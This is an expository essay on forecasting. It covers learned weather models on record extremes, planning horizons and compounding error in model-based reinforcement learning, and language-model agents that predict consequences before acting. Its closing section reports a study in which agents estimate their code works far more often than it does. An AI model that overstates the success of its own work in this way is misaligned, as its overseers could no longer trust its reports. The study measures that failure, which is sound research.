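Zhang and colleagues also ran a much broader test on heat, cold and wind records set in 2018 and 2020. They counted more than 160,000 heat records for 2020 alone, treating each place and time separately. ECMWF's single high-resolution physical run was more accurate than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at nearly every lead time. The learned models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

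Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair because the three learned models were trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If a day could equally well reach 36 or 40 degrees and the record is 39, such a model will forecast 38, which breaks no record. A single physical run will show 40 about half the time.

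One comparison of ensembles used forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, Google DeepMind's learned ensembles WeatherNext 2 and GenCast had Brier scores for record heat 24 and 21 per cent better than the physical ensemble's. Correcting the physical ensemble for its past errors improved its score by 14 per cent. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every run of the uncorrected physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. During the July 2022 heatwave, London was hotter than every physical run had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

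This is the fairer test for anyone issuing heat warnings, since weather services already rely on ensembles. But it covers only one year and one variable, and the ranking depended partly on which reconstruction of the weather was treated as the truth. The results against ERA5 were mixed. The learned models again did better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7 to 19 per cent on record heat.

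Physical simulation has a clearer advantage in forecasting the strength of cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2's underlying model, FGN, predicted the paths of about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025 better than the physical ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, while the physical ensemble's average error was below 10 per cent. ERA5 also understates cyclone winds, so the AI models probably got some of this error from their training data.

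### What makes weather unusual

Weather forecasters know the equations that govern what they simulate, while people who predict how a school will be built or how a dictator will react have nothing comparable. The equations also let a physical model simulate situations with no precedent, which is most useful when the reference class has the fewest cases.

Forecasters also measure the starting state in great detail, and they can tell to within a few days when those measurements will stop improving the forecast. A project planner usually has much less information, such as what the contractor promised and how last week went.

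ECMWF also gets fast feedback. It learns within days how far its forecasts missed across the whole globe, whereas Kahneman's textbook team waited eight years for a single result. ECMWF can therefore estimate the bias and noise in its forecasts and correct for them. According to Haiden and colleagues, the share of its ensemble forecasts with large temperature errors fell from about 7 to 3 per cent over 20 years.

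## How far should a learning machine simulate before it acts?

A robot that learns by trial and error has no equations like those in a physical weather model, so it has to estimate from experience how its surroundings respond. The estimate will be worst for situations the robot has rarely met. If the robot simulates too far ahead, it may choose an action because of a future that cannot happen. Its designer therefore has to decide how many steps it should simulate and what it should rely on beyond that point.

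### Learning with and without a world model

Reinforcement learning aims to find a good policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. Model-free methods learn the policy directly from the rewards of past actions. Model-based methods also learn a world model, and the survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using it. The agent can compare simulated futures when it decides, or it can practise in simulation beforehand and then act without simulating.

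Both kinds of method usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35 per cent of its size. Researchers often treat 1 ÷ (1 − γ) as the agent's horizon, which is 10 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99.

A model-free agent can learn a value function one step at a time. Suppose a warehouse robot's value function gives 5 for shelf 12 and 8 for shelf 13. The robot moves from one to the other and earns nothing on the way. With γ at 0.9, this step suggests that shelf 12 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the robot moves its estimate part of the way there, perhaps a tenth:

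5 + 0.1 × (7.2 − 5) = 5.22

After thousands of such updates, the reward at the packing station raises the values of distant shelves, although the robot has never simulated the route.

Real steps take a lot of time and resources, so many agents also use experience replay. The agent stores each step in memory as a state, an action, a reward and the next state, then repeatedly samples old steps at random and updates on them again. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) counts this as a form of planning because the agent improves through more computation, without new data.

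### Where the likeness to a reference class ends

A value function summarises what followed similar states, as Fox's estimate summarised what happened to similar teams. A replay memory is closer to the list of cases. Neither is fully a reference class, mainly because the outcomes depend on the policy that produced them.

If the robot used to turn left after shelf 12, into a blocked aisle, its records link shelf 12 to long delays. Once it has learned to turn right, those records overstate the delay it should expect. Some algorithms reduce this problem by valuing the next state according to the best action known there, regardless of which action the robot took at the time. They still have little data on actions that the robot rarely tried.

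The value function is also built partly from its own estimates. The 7.2 in the example depends on the estimate of 8 for shelf 13, so an error in one shelf's value spreads to its neighbours. If a neural network computes the values, nobody chooses the reference class. Training determines which states the network treats as similar, and it may group two aisles that look alike but lead to different places.

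### How errors compound

Suppose a world model has a 1 per cent chance at each step of leaving the true path, and a rollout that leaves it never returns. The chance of still being on the path after *t* steps is 0.99^*t*:

| Steps | Chance of still being on the true path |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the school with ten construction stages, so a model that looks excellent when researchers test it one step at a time can be useless over a few hundred steps.

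Leaving the true path does harm only if it changes the reward that the agent expects. A result called the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how large that harm can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let *d* be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and *r* its largest error about the reward for a step. For any fixed policy,

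error in value ≤ *r* ÷ (1 − γ) + γ*d* ÷ (1 − γ)²

If a model's reward predictions are off by at most *r* at each step, the total error over the whole horizon is at most *r* ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An error in predicting the next state is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − γ) twice, because each wrong prediction can also affect every later step.

The lemma is very pessimistic about long horizons. With γ at 0.99 and *d* at 1 per cent, it allows an error of 99 when the largest possible value is 100. Lobel and Parr traced this to a kind of double counting. The lemma lets the model misplace a further 1 per cent of the total probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. In fact only the part still on the true path can go astray, and that part is at least (1 − *d*)^*t*. Using this, they proved a better limit:

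error in value ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − *d*))

The table compares the two for a model that is right about rewards and wrong about 1 per cent of next states.

| Discount factor γ | Horizon in steps | Largest possible value | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

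The new limit is the lowest possible, because one case reaches it. In that case, a state pays 1 at every step forever, but the model wrongly gives a 1 per cent chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit. With γ at 0.99, the first state's true value is 100 and the model's value is about 50. The model's error has the same effect as heavier discounting, cutting the agent's horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

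An agent that uses a faulty model to choose its policy can lose up to twice the model's largest error in valuing a policy, because the model may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. Typical errors do less damage.

### Why a worse model needs a shorter horizon

If far-off predictions are unreliable, an agent may do better to ignore them, even when far-off rewards matter. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed when this is so. They separated the discount factor that defines success, γ_true, from the one that the agent plans with, γ. The agent tries every action *n* times in every state, builds a model from the results and finds the best policy for that model. With rewards of at most 1, its loss compared with the best possible policy is, with probability 1 − δ, no more than

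(γ_true − γ) ÷ ((1 − γ_true)(1 − γ)) + (2 ÷ (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2*SAN* ÷ δ) ÷ 2*n*)

Here *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *N* the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal at the planning horizon. The part before the plus sign is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_true. The rest is the loss from planning with an imperfect model, which rises with the horizon and falls as the agent gathers data. The horizon that best balances the two therefore gets longer as *n* grows.

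Even a planner with unlimited computing power can gain from looking less far ahead, because doing so reduces *N*, the number of policies that could be best. At γ = 0 only one policy can be best, the one that always takes the largest immediate reward. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best when γ is close to 1. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them looks best in the model by luck. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it resembles the editor's mistake about her most impressive manuscripts.

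Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated environments of that size, with a true discount factor of 0.99. Policies planned over longer horizons always looked better in the model. In the real environment, performance improved up to an intermediate horizon and then got worse. The best horizon was longer when the agent had tried each action 20 times than when it had tried each twice.

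The formula is much too loose for picking a horizon. When the true γ is 0.99, it allows planning with a γ of 0.9 to lose up to 90 out of a possible 100 from short-sightedness alone. But it does show the direction of the effect. A shorter horizon limits how much a noisy simulation can change the decision, much as the shrinkage weight does in the school example.

### Many short rollouts from real states

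In 2019 many model-based methods started each rollout at the beginning of the task, so a task of 1,000 steps needed a rollout of 1,000 steps. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separated the two lengths with a method called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every step.
2. It trains seven neural networks on the stored steps to predict the next state and the reward.
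3. It picks stored states at random and simulates *k* steps from each with its current policy, using a randomly chosen network for every step. It runs 400 of these rollouts for each real step.
4. It improves its policy and value function on the simulated steps, with 20 to 40 updates for each real step.

Each rollout starts from a state the agent has actually visited and ends before the simulation's errors grow large. Together, many short rollouts can still cover the whole task.

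Janner and colleagues first looked for a guarantee. In their formula *R* is the largest reward, *m* is the model's error on data from the old policy that gathered it, and *p* measures how far the current policy has moved away from the old one. The return, meaning the total discounted reward, then satisfies

true return ≥ simulated return − 2*R* × [γ^(*k*+1)*p* ÷ (1 − γ)² + (γ^*k* + 2)*p* ÷ (1 − γ) + *k*(*m* + 2*p*) ÷ (1 − γ)]

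The terms with γ^*k* shrink as the rollout gets longer. They arise because a rollout starts from a state that the old policy reached, and the current policy needs some steps to get to the states it would visit itself. The last term grows with *k* because model errors accumulate.

Taken literally, the guarantee implies that the machine should not simulate at all. Adding one step to a rollout of length *k* reduces the shrinking terms by γ^*k* × *p* ÷ (1 − γ) and raises the last term by (*m* + 2*p*) ÷ (1 − γ). Since γ^*k* is never more than 1, the increase is at least twice the reduction, even if *m* is zero, meaning that the model is perfect on all the data it has seen.

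The 2*p* causes this odd result. It amounts to assuming that the model's error rises by two units for every unit the policy changes, as if the model had learned nothing that carries over to new behaviour. Janner and colleagues tested this assumption by training a model on data from one policy, then changing the policy step by step and measuring the model's error without retraining it. The error rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

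They then replaced *m* + 2*p* with *m*′, the model's measured error under the current policy. An extra step now pays for itself as long as

*m*′ < γ^*k* × *p*

Suppose γ is 0.99 and *p* is 0.1. The best simulation length is 69 steps if *m*′ is 0.05 and 11 steps if *m*′ is 0.09. If *m*′ is 0.1 or more, the agent should not use the model. Simulation is worthwhile when the model's error under the new policy (*m*′) is smaller than the change in policy since the data were collected (*p*).

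The experiments used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics program that stood in for the real world. On a four-legged robot called Ant, MBPO needed 300,000 steps to reach the performance that soft actor-critic, a leading model-free method, reached after 3 million. MBPO also uses soft actor-critic to update its policy, so the gain came from the model. Giving soft actor-critic as many updates per real step, without the model, sped it up only slightly.

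Janner and colleagues varied the rollout length on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 as the model improved worked best, and using single steps throughout kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies than short rollouts did. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for the robot to learn effectively. For Ant and a humanoid robot, the rollouts grew to 25 steps, in tasks that last 1,000 steps.

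In *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts*, Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2020) simulated only one step from each starting state, but chose those states to make the simulated data as varied as possible. Their agent matched MBPO's results with a quarter of the policy updates, so much of the benefit of longer rollouts may come from more varied data.

### When a policy can steer back to the path

The calculation with 0.99^*t* assumes that a rollout that leaves the true path never returns. In many tasks it returns because the policy corrects it. If the model tilts a simulated bicycle too far to the left, a good rider's policy steers left to recover, and a few steps later the simulated and real bicycles are both upright.

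Let *a* be the factor by which a gap between the simulated state and the real one grows or shrinks in one step, and let the model add a new error *e* each time:

gap at next step = *a* × gap now + *e*

If *a* is 0.9, the gap levels off at 10*e* as the rollout gets longer. If *a* is 1, it reaches 100*e* after 100 steps, and if *a* is 1.1, it reaches about 138,000*e*. Errors in simulating the atmosphere, which nobody steers, grow as in the last case.

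In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024) tested world models on a standard exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They trained the models on 20,000 steps of random movement, during which the pole fell after 22 steps on average. When they fed a model a fixed list of actions, its rollout drifted steadily from the truth, and even the best model could not stay close for hundreds of steps. But when a policy chose each action in response to the simulated state, the rollouts stayed close to the truth with every model except one that they had barely trained.

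They also used 1,000-step rollouts to estimate the value of different states, and compared these estimates with a value function learned from the same data without a model. Values could reach about 100. The root mean squared error was 3.9 for the rollouts and 26.1 for the value function. A neural network of the same size, trained on the rollouts' estimates, had an error of only 6.4, so the value function's larger error was not due to the size of its network.

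The likely reason is that every recorded attempt ended quickly, so the memory held no example of a competent policy balancing the pole for 1,000 steps. The value function had to infer that outcome from its own estimates, while the rollouts could combine short movements from the data. Learned weather models benefit in the same way from recombining familiar local patterns.

Balancing a pole is one of the easiest tests for long rollouts, because a good policy keeps returning the cart to the same few states. A robot navigating a building doesn't keep returning to the same states, and one wrong turn in the model can take it to a different room. Janner and colleagues' Hopper task is somewhere between the two. Its policy responded to the simulated state, but 500-step rollouts still failed.

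### Replaying the past instead of simulating

A world model is useful only if it improves on replaying the stored experience it was trained on. Van Hasselt and colleagues pointed out that if a model reproduces every stored step perfectly and the agent uses it only to repeat those steps, the agent's updates are exactly the same as with replay. An imperfect model used this way should do no better than replay, and it takes more computing.

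Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari video games, where a model-based method called SimPLe had recently drawn attention for learning from only about two hours of play. SimPLe's inventors had compared it with Rainbow DQN, a replay-based method whose settings other researchers had tuned for 50 million steps of play. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted those settings to the small amount of data. Rainbow then started replaying after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and counted the actual rewards from 20 steps instead of 3 before adding its estimate of later rewards.

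| | SimPLe (world model) | Rainbow DQN (replay) |
|---|---|---|
| Real steps | 102,400 | 100,000 |
| Simulated or replayed steps | 15.2 million | 3.2 million |
| Games won in the comparison | 9 | 17 |

Rainbow reached SimPLe's median score after about 70,000 real steps and ended roughly 25 per cent ahead. SimPLe's apparent lead had come largely from comparison with a baseline that had unsuitable settings.

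MBPO seems to contradict this, since it beat its own model-free algorithm even with one-step rollouts. But unlike a memory, MBPO's model can start from a stored state and predict the result of the current policy's action, even if the robot has never tried that action there. Its prediction task is also easier, because it has to predict a robot's joint angles and speeds, while SimPLe had to predict the whole screen.

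Training on simulated steps can also make learning break down. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, for simple linear value functions, replaying complete stored episodes is stable, while replacing the stored next states with a model's predictions can make the values grow without limit. This happens when the model keeps predicting states that the agent rarely updates. The values of those states drift, and the agent copies the drift into the states it does update.

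For these reasons they recommended models mainly for looking ahead from the present state, which usually isn't in the memory. In a small maze with four rooms, their agent used a learned model to search several steps ahead before each move, and it learned faster when it searched deeper. If the model predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist, the agent walks into a wall and records what happened, which helps to correct the model.

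### Ending a short rollout with a value estimate

Looking ahead does not require simulating to the end. The agent can simulate *H* steps, add up the predicted rewards, and let the value function estimate everything after that:

estimate = reward₀ + γ × reward₁ + … + γ^(*H*−1) × reward_(*H*−1) + γ^*H* × value of the state reached

With *H* at 0 this is a pure lookup, and with a very large *H* it is a pure simulation. Each simulated step adds some model error, but it also pushes the value function's error further into the future, where discounting shrinks it. Suppose that the value function is off by 5, that γ is 0.9, and that each step adds either 0.1 or 0.3 to the error:

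| Steps simulated | Total error, better model (0.1 per step) | Total error, worse model (0.3 per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The better model should run for about 15 steps and the worse one for about 5. In practice, the designer doesn't know either error in advance and has often had to find a good *H* by trial and error for each task.

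A method from 2018 called STEVE makes the choice automatically. It trains several models and several value functions, uses them all to compute the estimate for each *H*, and gives more weight to the horizons where the estimates agree. Suppose the estimate is 40 with a variance of 100 when *H* is 0, 46 with a variance of 25 when *H* is 1, and 60 with a variance of 400 when *H* is 3. Weighting each by 1 divided by its variance gives 45.5, close to the one-step estimate. The estimates can agree and still be wrong, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake, just as project planners can.

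The right horizon can also differ from place to place. A robot may be able to predict its own movement across an empty floor for many steps, but not what happens when it bumps into a box. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns where its model goes wrong. At each real step, the agent measures the gap between the predicted state and the actual one, and it learns a value function that treats this gap as a reward. The value function estimates how much error a rollout of each length would accumulate from any given state. The agent then gives less weight to horizons with more expected error.

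Xiao and colleagues tested their method in a maze of four rooms with a model that was perfect in three of them and random in the fourth. The agent learned to look ahead in the three good rooms and to rely on its value function alone in the bad one. It learned faster than a model-free agent, while an agent that simulated five steps everywhere never settled on a good policy. In simulated robot tasks, where the agent had to learn its model from scratch, the method gave no advantage until they trained the model only on the half of the data that it could predict best. The best fixed horizon in all of the robot tasks was a single step.

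DeepMind's Go programs made a similar change for a different reason. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, judged a position partly with a value function and partly by playing the game out to the end with fast, fairly weak moves. AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped these playouts. It searched some moves ahead and judged the positions it reached with a neural network alone. Both programs could simulate the board perfectly, because they had the rules of Go. But a game finished with weak moves shows how weak players would fare from that position, which is the wrong reference class for a match between strong ones.

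### World-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Short rollouts from real states are still the standard advice. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) recommends starting them from many points along each real path, and describes newer methods that set the length from the model's uncertainty. One extension of MBPO lengthens or cuts short its rollouts in this way. Another method uses its model-based policy only when it estimates with high confidence that this policy is better, and otherwise uses a model-free one.

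*Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) describes an agent that decides before each action how many steps to simulate, from 0 up to a fixed maximum. At 0, it acts on what it observes, like an ordinary model-free agent. Otherwise, it takes the simulated future into account when choosing its action.

The agents that depend most on simulation are what *Horizon Imagination* (2026) calls world-model agents. They train their policies entirely on simulated rollouts and use real experience only to improve the model. The best known are the Dreamer series, and *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) examines why the long rollouts of the third version fail. It trained the agent to make a simulated two-legged body walk, then compared rollouts of 16 and 64 steps under the same policy. Its diagnosis is that the model reproduces how the body moves better than how forces change that movement. The test includes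 a comparison with a body that keeps its present speed, which is a form of trend extrapolation. The trained agent nevertheless walked well, with an average reward of 955 out of a possible 1,000. A policy can evidently learn a good deal from a model that is wrong about the distant future, although this was a single task and a single training run.

Other researchers are trying to make long rollouts more accurate because some tasks need them. A robot that has to put a cup in a drawer may get a reward only when it succeeds, so a five-step rollout from the start contains no reward. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies in this setting, longer imagined rollouts gave better policies throughout the range tested. The suggested reason is that longer rollouts reach success from earlier starting points. The world model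 was specially trained to limit compounding error. In a comparison on six tasks, an alternative model without that training drifted noticeably on several tasks from step 50, and by step 100 its predictions were badly corrupted on all three of the longest tasks. The comparison used one example per task, and the predicted images were judged by eye.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that agents should plan far ahead by taking larger steps rather than more steps. The agent predicts the result of reaching a subgoal, such as "drawer open", and plans from one subgoal to the next. If a task takes 100 small steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, the plan stays on the true path 37 per cent of the time. If the agent can instead predict five jumps of 20 steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of error, that rises to 77 per cent. The gain depends on predicting each jump more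 accurately than the 20 small steps it replaces, which together go wrong 18 per cent of the time. The agent also has to be able to reach the subgoals, because a plan to go through a locked door still fails, with the error now in the choice of subgoal.

The roadmap also warns that a planner's search favors plans its model overrates. If the agent compares 1,000 plans and the model overrates a few by accident, those few are likely to rank highest. One remedy it describes is a memory of specific past episodes, including rare successes and dead ends, which serves as a reference class within the simulation. The agent can use this memory to suggest subgoals or check the value of a plan.

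### How animals may choose

Animals seem to face the same choice. The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain has one system, centred on the prefrontal cortex, that simulates the consequences of actions, and another, in the dorsolateral striatum, that stores values learned from past rewards. In their theory, the system whose estimates are less uncertain at the time controls behaviour.

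This would explain an older finding about rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and experimenters then make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. After moderate training, the rat presses the lever much less, but after very long training it often keeps pressing. According to the theory, the stored value is unreliable early on, so the rat relies on simulating what the lever will bring. With enough practice, the stored value becomes more certain than the simulation, which always has some error from working through several steps. But the stored value reflects the food as it used to be, and it won't change until the rat presses the lever and gets the unpleasant food.

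Máté Lengyel and Dayan added another option in 2007, which is to remember what worked best before in the same situation and do it again. In their computer simulations, this did better than planning with a learned model when the animal had little experience of a complicated environment, because the model was still inaccurate and its errors added up over several steps. With more experience, planning overtook it. On this account, an animal in a new place would begin by repeating its best attempt, simulate once it knows the place better, and end up acting from habit.

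## Do language-model agents act better when they predict the consequences first?

Language-model agents simulate by describing what each available action would do. Their training text includes many accounts of what happens when someone deletes a file or presses a checkout button, so they can do this without equations, and often without training for the particular task. Simulating helps only if the descriptions are accurate enough and the agents use them well. Several agents with accurate simulators have made poor use of them.

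### Three ways to look ahead

In the simplest method, the agent's own language model predicts the result of each possible action. Suppose the agent has to cancel a hotel booking, and the page has the links "My trips", "Help" and "Book again". The model writes a sentence about each link, predicting that "My trips" will probably list the booking with a cancel button, "Help" will open a page of common questions, and "Book again" will start a new reservation. It then scores how close each result would bring the agent to its goal, perhaps 0.8, 0.3 and 0, and the agent clicks "My trips". The agent bases its next predictions on the real page that opens, so a mistake in the predicted page doesn't carry over to the next step.

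A separate world model can predict the consequences instead. In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent drafts a call to a software tool, the world model predicts the tool's reply, and the agent revises its plan before making any real calls. If the simulated reply from a tool named getNetworks lists three networks where the agent expected one, the agent can add a step to find out which one the user means. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a single world model that simulates seven kinds of software, including web pages, Android phones and command lines.

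Developers can also train the agent itself to forecast. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained an agent to write a short forecast at each step. The forecast describes how the agent expects the task to go, lists keywords it expects to find, and gives its chance of success, which works like a value function. If asked where a film's director was born, for example, the agent might predict that one search will give the director's name and another a biography, list "director" and "birthplace" as keywords, and put its chance of success at 70 per cent. It then runs the first search.

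### A test with a perfect simulator

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can handle images as well as text. Four tasks required a series of actions: crossing a frozen lake on a grid without falling in, walking to a target in a 3D scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto marked squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. Four others were sets of questions about pictures, mostly about where things are in space.

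Each model worked under three conditions. In the hidden condition, it acted without the simulator. In the optional condition, it could choose at every turn whether to try an action in the simulator or in the real environment. In the forced condition, it was instructed to simulate every action first. In the four action tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right.

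| Model | Success, hidden | Success, optional | Success, forced | Attempts with any simulation, when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 7% |
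| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 22% |

Access to the simulator lowered the average success rate of six models and raised it slightly for two. Requiring its use lowered the rate for all nine. The published rates imply 684 attempts per model in each condition, so GPT-5's gain of 0.01 is about seven more successes and could easily be due to chance. Most of the losses under forced use are far too large to be due to chance.

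The simulator never made a mistake, so the problem was when the models simulated and how they used the results. Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare runs with and without the simulator and label what had made the difference. Its main label agreed with human judgment in 82 per cent of the 60 cases they checked. Simulation sometimes led to better plans, but more often the models kept revising their plans without making progress, repeated the same actions or misread the simulator's output.

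Simulation also left the models fewer turns to act, because each attempt ended after 15 turns and the published procedure counts a simulated action as a turn. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini averaged about 12 simulations in 14 turns, which left roughly two real actions. Some of the harm from forced simulation may therefore come from running out of turns. Limiting only real actions would have been a fairer test of foresight, although simulation does take time and money in practice.

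Attempts with more simulations succeeded less often. This doesn't show that the extra simulations did harm, because a stuck agent will probably ask for more of them. Qian and colleagues interpreted repeated simulation calls as a sign of confusion.

The clearest gain was on the frozen lake task, a small grid with simple rules. GPT-5's success rate rose from 0.77 to 0.89 when it could choose whether to simulate and to 0.91 when it had to, so a capable model can use a simulator well on some tasks.

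For the picture questions, the simulator was Wan2.1, a model that generated video of the scene the agent described. Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 scored 0.68 without access to the simulator, 0.68 when using it was optional and 0.67 when it was required. When it was optional, GPT-5 never used it, and GPT-4o used it on about one question in 500.

On these questions the models tended to simulate the answer they already favoured, which could make a wrong guess look more plausible. People similarly become more confident in a possibility when someone asks them to explain it. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several rival guesses and compare them, as the hotel agent does with its three links. They tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less help with this.

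### Where looking ahead has helped

Designers can avoid the question of when to simulate by having an agent compare predicted outcomes at every step. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* with WebDreamer, an agent that describes the result of each possible click before making one. WebDreamer did substantially better on three benchmarks than agents that acted without simulating. It was also competitive with tree search, which tries out pages on the real site and then goes back, and was four to five times more efficient. But its results got worse when it simulated further ahead, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models.

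Predicting a result can also save the time a real trial would take. The survey describes FOREAGENT, an agent for machine-learning projects in which each training run takes hours. It predicts which of two candidate programs will perform better and, if it is confident enough, runs only that one.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write forecasts, it learned what a forecast looks like but not how to make a good one. It scored 37.4 per cent on average across seven sets of search questions, compared with 38.2 per cent for the same model fine-tuned without forecasts.

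They solved this by adding forecasts earlier, in a training stage that used 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of recorded agent runs. A recorded run shows what happened next, so they could insert a summary of the real future at a random point and train the model to predict it. After this stage, fine-tuning gave 41.8 per cent with forecasts and 39.9 per cent without them.

In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the agent earned rewards for correct answers, for keywords that did turn up later, and for accurate percentages. The last of these used the squared gap from the Brier score:

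reward = outcome − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that predicts an 80 per cent chance of success gets 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. If it predicts 30 per cent and fails, it loses only 0.09.

The agent trained with forecasts scored 50.6 per cent on the search questions, compared with 46.1 per cent for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without forecasts. On competition mathematics, the two agents averaged 29.5 and 28.0 per cent respectively. These gains are modest, and because the model had only 2 billion parameters, they are weak evidence of how much a large model would gain.

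### How accurately language models simulate

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how well language models can replace five text-based environments. In the one-step test, a model read the history of a task and the agent's latest action, then had to write the next state exactly as the environment would. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, saw three examples first, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was trained on tens of thousands of recorded runs.

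| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one step | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, one step | Trained Qwen2.5-7B, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventure | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Online shop | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| Software tools | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

For the last column, agents completed whole tasks in the simulator, and Li and colleagues replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. In the shop environment, for example, GPT-4o bought the right product in 29.4 per cent of attempts when working there directly but in only 16.5 per cent of the replays, a ratio of 0.56. A ratio near 1 means that plans made in the simulator succeed about as often as those made in the real environment.

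One-step accuracy does not predict this ratio well. The trained model reproduced only 71 per cent of the text adventure's states word for word, yet its ratio was 0.92, because the same room can be described in many ways. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues that matching text does not guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in the predicted state as in the real one, which is what matters for the agent.

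The shop is harder to simulate because no model can predict from general knowledge which products a search will return. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Restarting weather models with fresh measurements improves forecasts in a similar way.

Compounding error affects text as well. *PatchWorld* (2026) tested world models written as computer programs, scoring them from 0 to 1 on word overlap. A simple version's score fell from 0.56 after one simulated step to 0.40 after five, while the best version still scored 0.58 after five.

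Simulators can also be biased. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* cites a study that compared 31 language models playing users with 451 real people. Many of the simulated users were too polite and forgiving, so agents looked better than they were. The survey also cites tests on business software in which language models often failed to predict when one change would set off others that the agent could not see. Planners make a similar mistake when they picture each stage of a building project going as intended.

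### How far agents overrate their own chances

Agents also forecast whether they will succeed, and they are usually too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct.

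| Model | Code that worked | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

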